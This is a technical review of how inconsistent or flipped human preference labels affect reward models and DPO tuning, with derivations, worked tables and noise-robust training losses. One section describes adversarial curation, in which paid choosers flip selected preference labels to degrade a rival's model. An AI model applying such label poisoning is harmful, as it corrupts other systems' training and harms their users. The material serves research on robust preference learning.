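PRISM participants could rate several answers together, which may explain why someone would give the same ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100. The greeting may have scored low next to a warmer one and high next to a worse one. That may be a simpler explanation than the person having no preference, and it's hard to see how their values could account for the scores.

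The 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. More broadly in PRISM, they found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings, or 20%, were inconsistent. But only 65 of the 136 were ratings of the same response. Nearly all the others were ratings of different responses to the same prompt, and a careful labeller could have good reasons to rate those differently.

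The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They did this partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange, so the method largely determined the result. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, where their argument predicts the most serious problems.

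### Reworded prompts and changed verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of rewording using *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 281 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. In 16.7% of those cases, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. The figure was 5% for the pair about Goldman Sachs executives' education, 22% for the pair about software security and 24% for the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

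One person rated one version of the reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Across all participants, the version that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 80, and the version that presented the goal as maximising power output averaged 65. Random carelessness wouldn't usually produce a gap like that, so the wording probably had an effect. But people could reasonably think the version about ignoring alarms sounds more dangerous. A single researcher decided which prompts counted as equivalent, and with only three pairs, that decision matters a lot.

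Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, they measured inconsistency differently here. They grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistent.

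That measure can penalise people for making sensible distinctions. Someone who rates a harmless privacy question 10 and a request for stolen medical records 90 may be right both times, but will look less consistent within the theme than someone who rates every privacy prompt 80. Removing people who score as inconsistent could therefore remove some of the more discerning ones.

The more consistent half of the labellers rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. It could also mean that people who see most of a theme as harmful make fewer distinctions within it. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The abstract puts the effect of filtering at over 13 points, which is the gap between the two halves.

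The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. An appendix describes simulations in which five people at a time judged each prompt. Compared with the verdicts from all labellers, the verdicts on 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half judged them, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Removing half the labellers at random would probably flip some close verdicts too, but they don't report how many.

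All of this evidence comes from ratings, whereas preference tuning usually relies on choices between two responses. Someone who rates more generously on one day than another may still make the same choice every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't train a model on the filtered data, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Objections to the argument

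Some of the inconsistency could be inattention. Someone who gives a response 47 out of 100 when it only repeats the prompt probably didn't read it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and wording. The reactor prompts support this, because the wording shifted the average rating as well as individual ratings. The greeting is weaker evidence, since a person can pass an attention check and still drag a slider carelessly later. The explanation matters because longer time limits or better pay might reduce carelessness, but wouldn't help if people have no opinion about a greeting.

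Inconsistency might also average out in a large dataset, as random choices do. If nobody cares which of two greetings a model uses, even a perfect reward model should score them about equally. But a leaning that labellers share, such as towards less alarming wording, would remain. Ghafouri and colleagues need evidence of such a leaning to support their stronger conclusion. The reactor prompts provide some, but only for ratings of one pair of prompts.

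Another objection is that better statistical models could handle the problem, for example by estimating each labeller's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that they don't distinguish a missing preference from one that depends on context. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable. A statistical model can estimate the 75% without any data on why the person's choices vary. Developers need more data to determine whether the variation comes from something the tuned model should ignore, such as the order of the responses. They can collect it by randomising the order and repeating some pairs with different wording.

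Screening labellers by background is unlikely to make labels more consistent. In PluriHarms, age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in measured inconsistency among 97 labellers. If that also holds for pairwise choices, developers will have to test each labeller's consistency directly.

Repeating a small number of items may be affordable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15–20 repeats per person, which is too few to score an individual precisely. If someone makes the same choice on 70% of repeated items, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 20 percentage points, so a developer could barely distinguish that person from someone guessing.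 With 100 labellers, the developer could estimate average consistency to within about two points.

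## How random label errors change what the model learns

Random label errors, such as a tired labeller guessing or clicking the wrong button, don't favour any particular kind of response. With enough labels, the model still learns which of two responses people prefer, but it learns a weaker preference than people have, and the gap is largest for the clearest preferences.

### Learning from correct labels

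Dumoulin and colleagues work this out for a single labeller who follows the Luce choice rule, a model of choice from mathematical psychology. The rule assumes that the person has an implicit preference distribution, written $p^*$, which gives every possible response a share. The shares add up to one, and the chance of choosing a response depends on how its share compares with its rival's:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2)}$$

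If one response has three times the share of another, the person chooses it 75% of the time. Under this rule, the other 25% of choices reflect a mild preference rather than errors. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with each score equal to $\log p^*$.

The theorem is that a reward model trained on enough of these labels recovers $p^*$. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any pair, the average loss is smallest when the reward model's predicted probability equals the labeller's actual probability.
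2. The logistic function gives each gap its own probability, so the gaps must match as well: $r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \log p^*(y_1) - \log p^*(y_2)$.
3. Hold $y_2$ fixed and let $y_1$ run through all the other responses. Then $r(y_1)$ equals $\log p^*(y_1)$ plus a constant that is the same for every response.

In DPO, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model takes the place of the reward. Setting that equal to $\log p^*$ plus a constant, and solving for the policy, gives

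$$\pi_\theta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The table shows where DPO ends up for two values of β.

| Response | Reference model (%) | Labeller's $p^*$ (%) | Policy, β = 1 (%) | Policy, β = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 25 | 19 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 25 | 6 |

A small β exaggerates preferences even when every label is correct. With β at 1, the policy still reflects the reference model's tendency to write C. With β at 0.5, the policy writes A more often than the labeller's own share for A, and at 0.1 it writes A 99.9% of the time, although this labeller picks B over A one time in three.

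Dumoulin and colleagues tested both results on a toy problem in which each response was a number between −10 and 10. The simulated labeller preferred numbers in two separate ranges. After 32,768 comparisons, the reward model had recovered both ranges, and DPO policies at three values of β matched the formula.

$p^*$ does not describe the text the labeller would write. A text's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so long texts have very low probabilities. In a simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues took $p^*$ from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, the simulated labeller preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities for length reduced this to 5%. The theorem also covers only one labeller, and it fails when labels from two people with opposite tastes are pooled.

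### How random flips shrink the reward gap

Now let some labels be wrong. Take one pair, and let $\eta$ be the share of error-free labels that favour response A. A random error then reverses each label with probability ε, the flip rate. A recorded label favours A if the true choice was A and survived, or if it was B and flipped, so the recorded share is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta$$

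The reward model and DPO both learn only from $q$, which acts like a soft label, so the loss is lowest when the reward gap $\Delta$ in favour of A satisfies $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) point out in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the best gap moves from $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ with clean labels to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ with noisy ones. Their formula allows different flip rates for the two responses, in which case the errors favour one response. With equal rates, it reduces to the formula above.

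Suppose 90% of error-free labels favour A and the flip rate is 20%. Then $q$ is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.74, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The effect on the policy is larger, because training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.5, clean labels multiply these odds by 81 and noisy labels by only about 8. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger preferences.

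| True share for A (%) | Recorded share (%) | Gap, clean labels | Gap, noisy labels | Shift in odds, clean | Shift in odds, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 60 | 56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 75 | 65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 9-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 90 | 74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 81-fold | 8.1-fold |
| 99 | 79.4 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 9,801-fold | 15-fold |
| 99.9 | 79.9 | 6.91 | 1.38 | about 1 million-fold | 16-fold |

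Even if every error-free label favours A, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded labels will favour B, so $q$ can't exceed $1-\varepsilon$ and the gap can't exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This limit is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%, 2.20 at 10%, and 2.94 at 5%.

The gap reaches a ceiling when the updates from labels for A and labels for B cancel out. Each label moves the gap in proportion to how far the model's current prediction is from that label. At a gap of 1.39, the model predicts A with 80% confidence, so each label for A raises the gap by an amount proportional to 0.2, and each label for B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.8. Since four-fifths of the labels are for A and one-fifth are for B, the total increase equals the total decrease, and the gap stops growing.

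Random label errors leave the majority preference on the same side as long as the flip rate is below one half, because the formula for $q$ rearranges to $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(\eta - \tfrac12)$. But they shrink the difference between a fairly clear preference and an overwhelming one. An answer that 99.9% of clean labels reject may be dangerous, while one that 90% reject may only be clumsy. With clean labels, the log-odds of rejection are three times as large for the first answer as for the second. With noisy labels, they are only about a third larger.

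A developer could try to compensate by lowering β. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.24 restores the 81-fold shift for the 90% pair. But the 60% pair then shifts 2.8-fold and the 99% pair about 290-fold, whereas with clean labels they would shift 2.3-fold and 9,801-fold. No single β corrects all the pairs, because noise shrinks some gaps more than others.

The formula also treats each pair separately, while a reward model has to give each response one score. Suppose labellers without errors would prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each of these clean gaps is 2.20, so the gap between A and C is 4.39. At a flip rate of 20%, the best gaps for the three pairs taken separately are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. These can't all hold, since the first two add up to 2.09. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores put A 0.82 above B and B 0.82 above C, so A is 1.64 above C.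 A gap can therefore exceed the ceiling when comparisons with a third response support it, though every gap here is still far below its clean value.

A constant flip rate is a simplification. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate depend on the pair, which fits the evidence that people change slight preferences more often than strong ones. If labellers flip only 5% of labels on the 99% pair, its gap is 2.77 instead of the 1.35 at the constant rate. If they flip 35% on the 60% pair, its gap is 0.12 instead of 0.24. Errors then mostly erase mild preferences and do much less harm to clear ones.

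### When each pair has only one label

All of this assumes unlimited labels, but real datasets are tiny compared with the number of possible texts. In their language experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues used 32,768 pairs of sentences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, which allows roughly $10^{224}$ different sentences. They found it puzzling that such sparse data can steer a model at all. They suggest that the pretrained model may already be limited to plausible text, and that steering it in the right direction may not require a complete estimate of $p^*$.

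Random label errors raise the number of labels a developer needs to detect which response is better. For slight preferences, the number grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label is flipped. This factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore miss some preferences.

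A model can also memorise individual errors. Most real pairs get a single label, and training on it keeps widening the gap in favour of the output it marks as better. A model that could fit every pair separately would not be limited by the ceiling of 1.39. On pairs like the one in the 90% example, it would learn a huge gap in favour of A 74% of the time and in favour of B the other 26%.

The pairs are usually related. If many prompts ask for advice about a first date, a wrong label on one of them competes with correct labels on the rest, and the model learns something close to their average. But once the model reaches the balance point described above, the 20% of labels that are wrong supply half of the total push. The model can then reduce the loss further only by telling those pairs apart from the others, for example by an unusual name in the prompt. A large network trained on the same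 pairs many times can do this. Training on each pair only once limits this effect, because no label is repeated.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that standard DPO can overfit to noise because it treats every label as correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of flipped labels rises. This decline could come from smaller learned gaps between the two outputs, memorised errors or both. Developers can undo some of the damage by changing the loss function, but they first need to estimate how many labels are wrong, or which ones.

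### Repeating the process on the model's own output

Developers often go through several rounds, in which the tuned model writes new responses and labellers choose again. Under the DPO formula, each round multiplies the odds between A and B again if it uses the latest policy as its new reference model. In the 90% example with β at 0.5, one clean round shifts the odds 81-fold, and two noisy rounds shift them about 66-fold. Repetition can therefore make up for noise, but it also exaggerates mild preferences. If the developer keeps the original reference model throughout, extra rounds of labels on the same pairs don't change the odds that training aims for.

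*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler loop with no rejected responses and no penalty. A model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. This already happens with images. The image generator Midjourney shows users four versions of a picture, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge.

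With two candidates and two kinds of response, the mathematics is short. Let $p$ be the share of the model's responses that are of kind A. Both candidates are A with probability $p^2$, and then the pick is A whatever the person does. The candidates differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the person picks A with probability $q$. A model that copies the picks exactly therefore writes A with probability

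$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

The next table starts from an even mix and uses the same preference and flip rate as before.

| Round | Share of A, clean labels ($q$ = 0.9) | Share of A, noisy labels ($q$ = 0.74) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The noisy loop needs six rounds to pass the level that the clean loop reaches in three. Subtracting $p$ from both sides of the formula gives the change per round, $p(1-p)(2q-1)$. Random flips multiply $2q-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.6 here, so they slow the drift towards A but don't stop it. The drift reverses only if $q$ falls below one half. When the true majority prefers A, random flips can cause that only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

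Noise changes the model's final outputs in a single round of DPO, but in this loop it changes only how long the model takes to reach them, since both versions end up producing only A. Even when the preference is weak and people pick A 51% of the time, A's share grows from 50% to 99% in about 230 rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version for any number of candidates $K$ and any bounded reward $r$, with people choosing by the Luce rule. The average of $e^r$ over the model's responses rises each round by at least

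$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{\text{highest value of } e^{r}}$$

The variance measures how much the responses still differ in quality, so the guaranteed gain is largest while the model's output is varied and shrinks as the choices remove that variety. In the limit, the variance is zero and the model produces only the responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to one another.

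With $K$ candidates, one round can make a response at most $K$ times as probable, so choosing between two changes the model less than choosing among ten. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of choosing and retraining give the same result as a single run of RLHF with β equal to $1/t$. Ten rounds would correspond to a β of 0.1, without anyone training a reward model or setting a penalty.

Mixing in other data changes the outcome. If half of the training data in the two-kinds example always comes from the original, evenly mixed model, the share of A settles at 68% with clean labels and 61% with noisy ones. B no longer disappears, but noise again affects the final result as well as how fast the loop reaches it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with enough real or original data in every round, the reward stays above its starting level and the model stays within a fixed distance of the data it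 began with.

Their experiments used toy data and small images, not text. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, they simulated people who like aeroplanes. Each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on the 2,500 that the simulated people picked. Over ten rounds, aeroplanes displaced the other nine classes. In a second test, the simulated chooser preferred images that a classifier recognised with high confidence. This rule didn't favour any class explicitly, but the classes still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

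These choosers all share one reward function and follow it with some randomness but no hidden motives. They choose for a single model that learns only from itself. Later work drops each of these assumptions.

### Hostile choosers

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to choose badly on a rival's platform. They show that the change in genuine users' reward is the sum of a gain from honest choosers, which depends on the variance of that reward, as before, and a term from hostile choosers, which depends on the covariance between what they reward and what genuine users want. The reward is still guaranteed to rise if this covariance is positive or zero, but not if it is negative.

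An attack can fail even when the covariance is negative. In the two-kinds example, suppose a fraction of choosers always picks B while the rest pick A 90% of the time. Then $q$ stays above one half until the hostile fraction passes 44%. Choosers who toss a coin never bring $q$ below one half, however many there are.

Attackers do more damage by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random. In the main experiment, also on CIFAR-10, simulated users ranked the ten classes from aeroplanes down to trucks. Wei and Zhang flipped 20% of the preference labels, either at random or with an algorithm that looked for the most damaging ones. With random flips, the model still produced a fair number of images from the favourite classes, but with targeted flips it came, over repeated rounds, to produce mostly images from the three least popular classes.

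The random flips were more disruptive than expected from the formula for $q$. The average reward rose slightly, then fluctuated, and the result varied a lot from run to run. This may be because a reward model trained on the flipped labels made the choices. Its mistakes apply to every image it judges, so the errors in its choices are correlated even though the label errors were independent. The same could happen in RLHF, where the policy also learns from a reward model trained on the labels.

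Adding real images pulled the model back towards the ordinary mix of classes, which the users didn't want either, so it didn't defend against the attack. Wei and Zhang note that filtering out unusual choices could also remove genuine minority preferences.

### Varied choosers

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random variation to each judgement to represent both differences between people and inconsistency within one person. The retraining loop still converges on the responses with the highest average appeal, but for a finite number of candidates, the proof requires the variation to have the same distribution for every response. This assumption fits random error better than lasting disagreement, which tends to concentrate on particular responses.

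They also prove that without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can lead to a completely different final model if other responses are close enough to the top. In the two-kinds example, the model ends up writing only A at a $q$ of 0.51 and only B at 0.49. A slight systematic error in the labels could cause that switch, but random flips could not.

Enough reference data removes this fragility. The proof for a finite set of candidates requires reference data to make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of each round's training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates people choose between. That is more than half for two candidates and more than three-quarters for four. With two candidates and 60% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 can't move the share of any kind of response by more than 10 percentage points, however many rounds follow. Zhao and colleagues leave open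 whether the loop converges with less reference data than the proof requires. Their paper includes no experiments.

In two more recent papers, the preferences change between rounds. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting reward signals from round to round so that no single preference dominates. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the model's outputs gradually change what users like, and those users then choose the next round's data, so a formula with a fixed $\eta$ no longer describes the process.

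### Models that learn from each other

Much of the text and imagery that a model trains on comes from other models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that each train on real data, their own output and the other's output in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. They find that more human curation for one model can lower that model's reward or the other's, even though it always helps a model that learns alone.

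The worked example pairs a text model with an image model. People's choices push the text model in a direction that should improve its reward, but the image model's response reverses the effect. With the numbers used, though, the two models would never settle, because each cycle of updates multiplies part of any deviation from the balance point by about −1.6, so they would swing further from it each time. The example shows that the equations allow a reversal, but not that training would reach one.

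The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained two image models on CIFAR-10, with simulated people preferring warm colours from one and cool colours from the other. They then raised the human-chosen share of the first model's data from 50% to 60%. The model's reward rose as long as no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model, but fell in a setting where that share was larger. The change also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the choices may not account for the whole effect.

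Zhang and colleagues also ran a small experiment on text, the only one on these loops to use it. One copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, learned to summarise long articles, and another learned to paraphrase short passages. Each trained only on data from the other, with no real text. Their rewards on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved on the kind of input the other usually handled. The experiment didn't reproduce the reversal seen with images, but it showed that chosen data can fail to improve performance on the task a developer cares about.

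## Experiments with corrupted labels, and training methods that allow for errors

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a known share of the labels and comparing the resulting models. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that are small by today's standards. They treated the judgments of an 11-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers grouped these into four pairs, labelled the pairs with a chosen share of errors, and tuned the small model on them with DPO. They then used the gold model to compare the tuned model's responses with the untuned model's. They ran each condition five to ten times, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

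The experiments introduced errors in three ways. Random noise reverses each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley–Terry model after dividing the gap between the gold scores by a constant, so most errors fall on pairs with similar scores. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each gold score and labels the response with the higher result as preferred, which imitates an AI labeller that scores responses imprecisely.

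It's debatable whether stochastic noise is error at all. With the constant at 1, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which reward models assume labellers follow. Judging by the constants the researchers needed for each noise rate, a labeller who chose exactly this way would have contradicted the gold model on just over 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs, and so would have counted as quite noisy.

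At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The three kinds of noise had similar effects at the same rate. Tuning still helped at 45% noise, where the tuned model won more than half of its comparisons. When the labels were random, it won less than half, so tuning made the model worse.

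Random label flips limit the reward gap, which helps to explain this curve. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, and the reference model writes each half the time. DPO then multiplies the odds of writing A by $\big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\big)^{1/\beta}$, where ε is the flip rate. The table shows how often the tuned policy writes A.

| Flip rate (%) | Policy writes A, β = 0.5 (%) | Policy writes A, β = 1 (%) |
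|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.8 | 90 |
| 20 | 94.1 | 80 |
| 30 | 84.5 | 70 |
| 40 | 69.2 | 60 |
| 45 | 59.9 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

With β at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the share falls by about 5 points when noise rises from 10% to 20%, and by 19 when noise rises from 40% to 50%. Win rates are a different measure, but they also fall slowly at first and then steeply.

The right-hand column suggests why a stronger KL penalty doesn't protect the model from wrong labels. Most labels are still correct, so keeping the policy closer to the reference model mostly limits how much it improves. Gao and colleagues found that raising β, the strength of the penalty, generally failed to help and sometimes hurt. They also found that more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, hurt considerably.

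### Sample size and separability

How much noise a model tolerates also depends on the data. Im and Li study this with a simplified model of tuning that stops after a limited number of steps. The language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Prompts for which one answer is right cluster around one direction, and prompts for which the other answer is right cluster around another. If the two clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero with high probability as long as

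$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled examples, $c$ measures how tightly each cluster holds together and $C$ is a constant. Going from 200 examples to 20,000 brings the tolerable flip rate about seven times closer to 50%. When the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(c^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, so halving $c$ requires about four times as many.

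Im and Li tested this by tuning Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's collections of statements about particular traits, with up to half of the labels flipped. The average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between parties who never communicate), but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the first trait stayed high at much higher flip rates, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly.

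The distance depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both traits further and tolerated noise best. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and did worst. A developer can measure this distance before training to judge whether plain DPO is likely to handle noisy labels. But Im and Li measured how well a model picks the preferred answer, not the quality of the text it writes. Their theory also covers only a choice between two fixed one-token answers.

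In September 2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reported a much larger experiment. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy condition, which they ran with the two smaller sizes, they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's own choices. They tested the reward models without training a policy. For each of 128 new prompts, they took the response the reward model scored highest out of up to 8,192 and checked its gold score.

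The highest gold score reached this way grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without noise. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. Each fit had its own height and slope, so noise could still have lowered the scores even though the curve kept its shape. Such a curve also rises extremely slowly. Raising the score again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

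These three sets of results are consistent if we consider how much information the labels contain. For detecting a slight preference, 100,000 labels with a random flip rate of 30% are as informative as about 16,000 clean ones. The equivalent is about 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. A developer with many labels can therefore tolerate moderate noise, but above 40% each further percentage point removes a large part of the remaining information. Pairs in which one output is clearly better need fewer labels. On Aouad and colleagues' curve, cutting the dataset from 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 would lose only a third of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.

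The changed labels behind the 33.6% figure were mostly on close pairs, where choosing wrongly matters least, so the figure doesn't prove that any dataset can absorb that many errors. Flipping a third of the labels evenly across close and obvious pairs would be a harder test.

### Robust and conservative DPO

If a developer knows the flip rate, a different loss can undo the shrinkage. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the loss that the opposite label would have given. Let $L$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and $L_{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the same pair with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The robust loss is

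$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rev}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the robust loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is correct, and the formula applies as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is reversed, so $L$ and $L_{\text{rev}}$ change places. In the weighted average of the two cases, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the coefficients of the loss for the correct label add up to $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1.

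Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed in 2023, looks similar but adds the second term:

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rev}}$$

This is label smoothing, a common technique for making classifiers less confident. It treats each recorded label as a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$.

In the earlier example, 90% of error-free labels favour A, and a 20% flip rate lowers the recorded share to 74%. The robust loss gives the label for A a total weight of (0.74 × 0.8 − 0.26 × 0.2) / 0.6, or 0.9, which recovers the original preference. The conservative loss gives it a weight of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64, which weakens the preference beyond what the noise had already done.

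The last column of the table below shows how strongly a single label pushes a policy that already predicts that label with 95% confidence. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

| Loss | Learned share for A (%) | Reward gap | Push at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 90 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| Conservative DPO | 64 | 0.59 | −0.15 |

Robust DPO is meant to recover the true strength of preferences when the data contain enough similar pairs for labelling errors to average out. Conservative DPO is meant to prevent overconfidence when most pairs have only one label, which the model could memorise. On a pair with a single label and ε, the assumed rate of flipped labels, set to 0.2, conservative DPO stops widening the reward gap between the two outputs at 1.39. Ordinary DPO and robust DPO both keep widening it, but the gradient fades towards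 zero in ordinary DPO and never falls below 0.33 in robust DPO. A model that memorises individual labels could therefore do worse with robust DPO than with no correction.

Papers sometimes confuse the two. *When Human Preferences Flip* groups both under losses "also known as label smoothing", although one strengthens the learned preference and the other weakens it.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to determine the correct labels, then flipped 40% of them. They also tested both on Anthropic's dialogues, with no added errors and ε set to 0.1. The film-review rows below give the average sentiment of the tuned model's reviews, where the highest possible score is 1. The dialogue rows give the improvement in win rate over the model before preference tuning.

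| Test | No correction | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2 Large (%) | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B (%) | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

The robust loss matched the 0.99 that DPO reached on clean film reviews. That test suits the method almost perfectly, because the researchers flipped labels at a constant rate, gave the method that rate and had already removed the close pairs. The gains are smaller in the dialogue results, which are more relevant to real data. Conservative smoothing helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model but hurt in all three DPO tests.

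### When some pairs are more prone to error

FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ and minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the policy's predicted chance of the recorded choice. The bracket is the chance of seeing the recorded label once flips are possible. With a constant flip rate of 20% and a recorded share of 74%, the loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.9, the same answer that robust DPO gives.

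Ordinary DPO and FA-DPO weight individual labels differently. If the policy gives the recorded choice only a 5% chance, ordinary DPO gives that label a weight of 0.95 in the gradient. FA-DPO with $\varepsilon_x$ at 0.2 gives it a weight of 0.12, because the label is probably a mistake if the policy is right. If $\varepsilon_x$ rises above one half, the weight becomes negative and training favours the rejected response.

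A small statistical model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the policy scores them. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy. In one setting with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised the win rate from 53% to 83%.

The next table shows win rates against the untuned model after the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. HH-Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones.

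| Model and data | Ordinary DPO (%) | Conservative (%) | Robust (%) | FA-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 69.8 |
| Pythia 1B, HH-Golden | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 | 59.0 |

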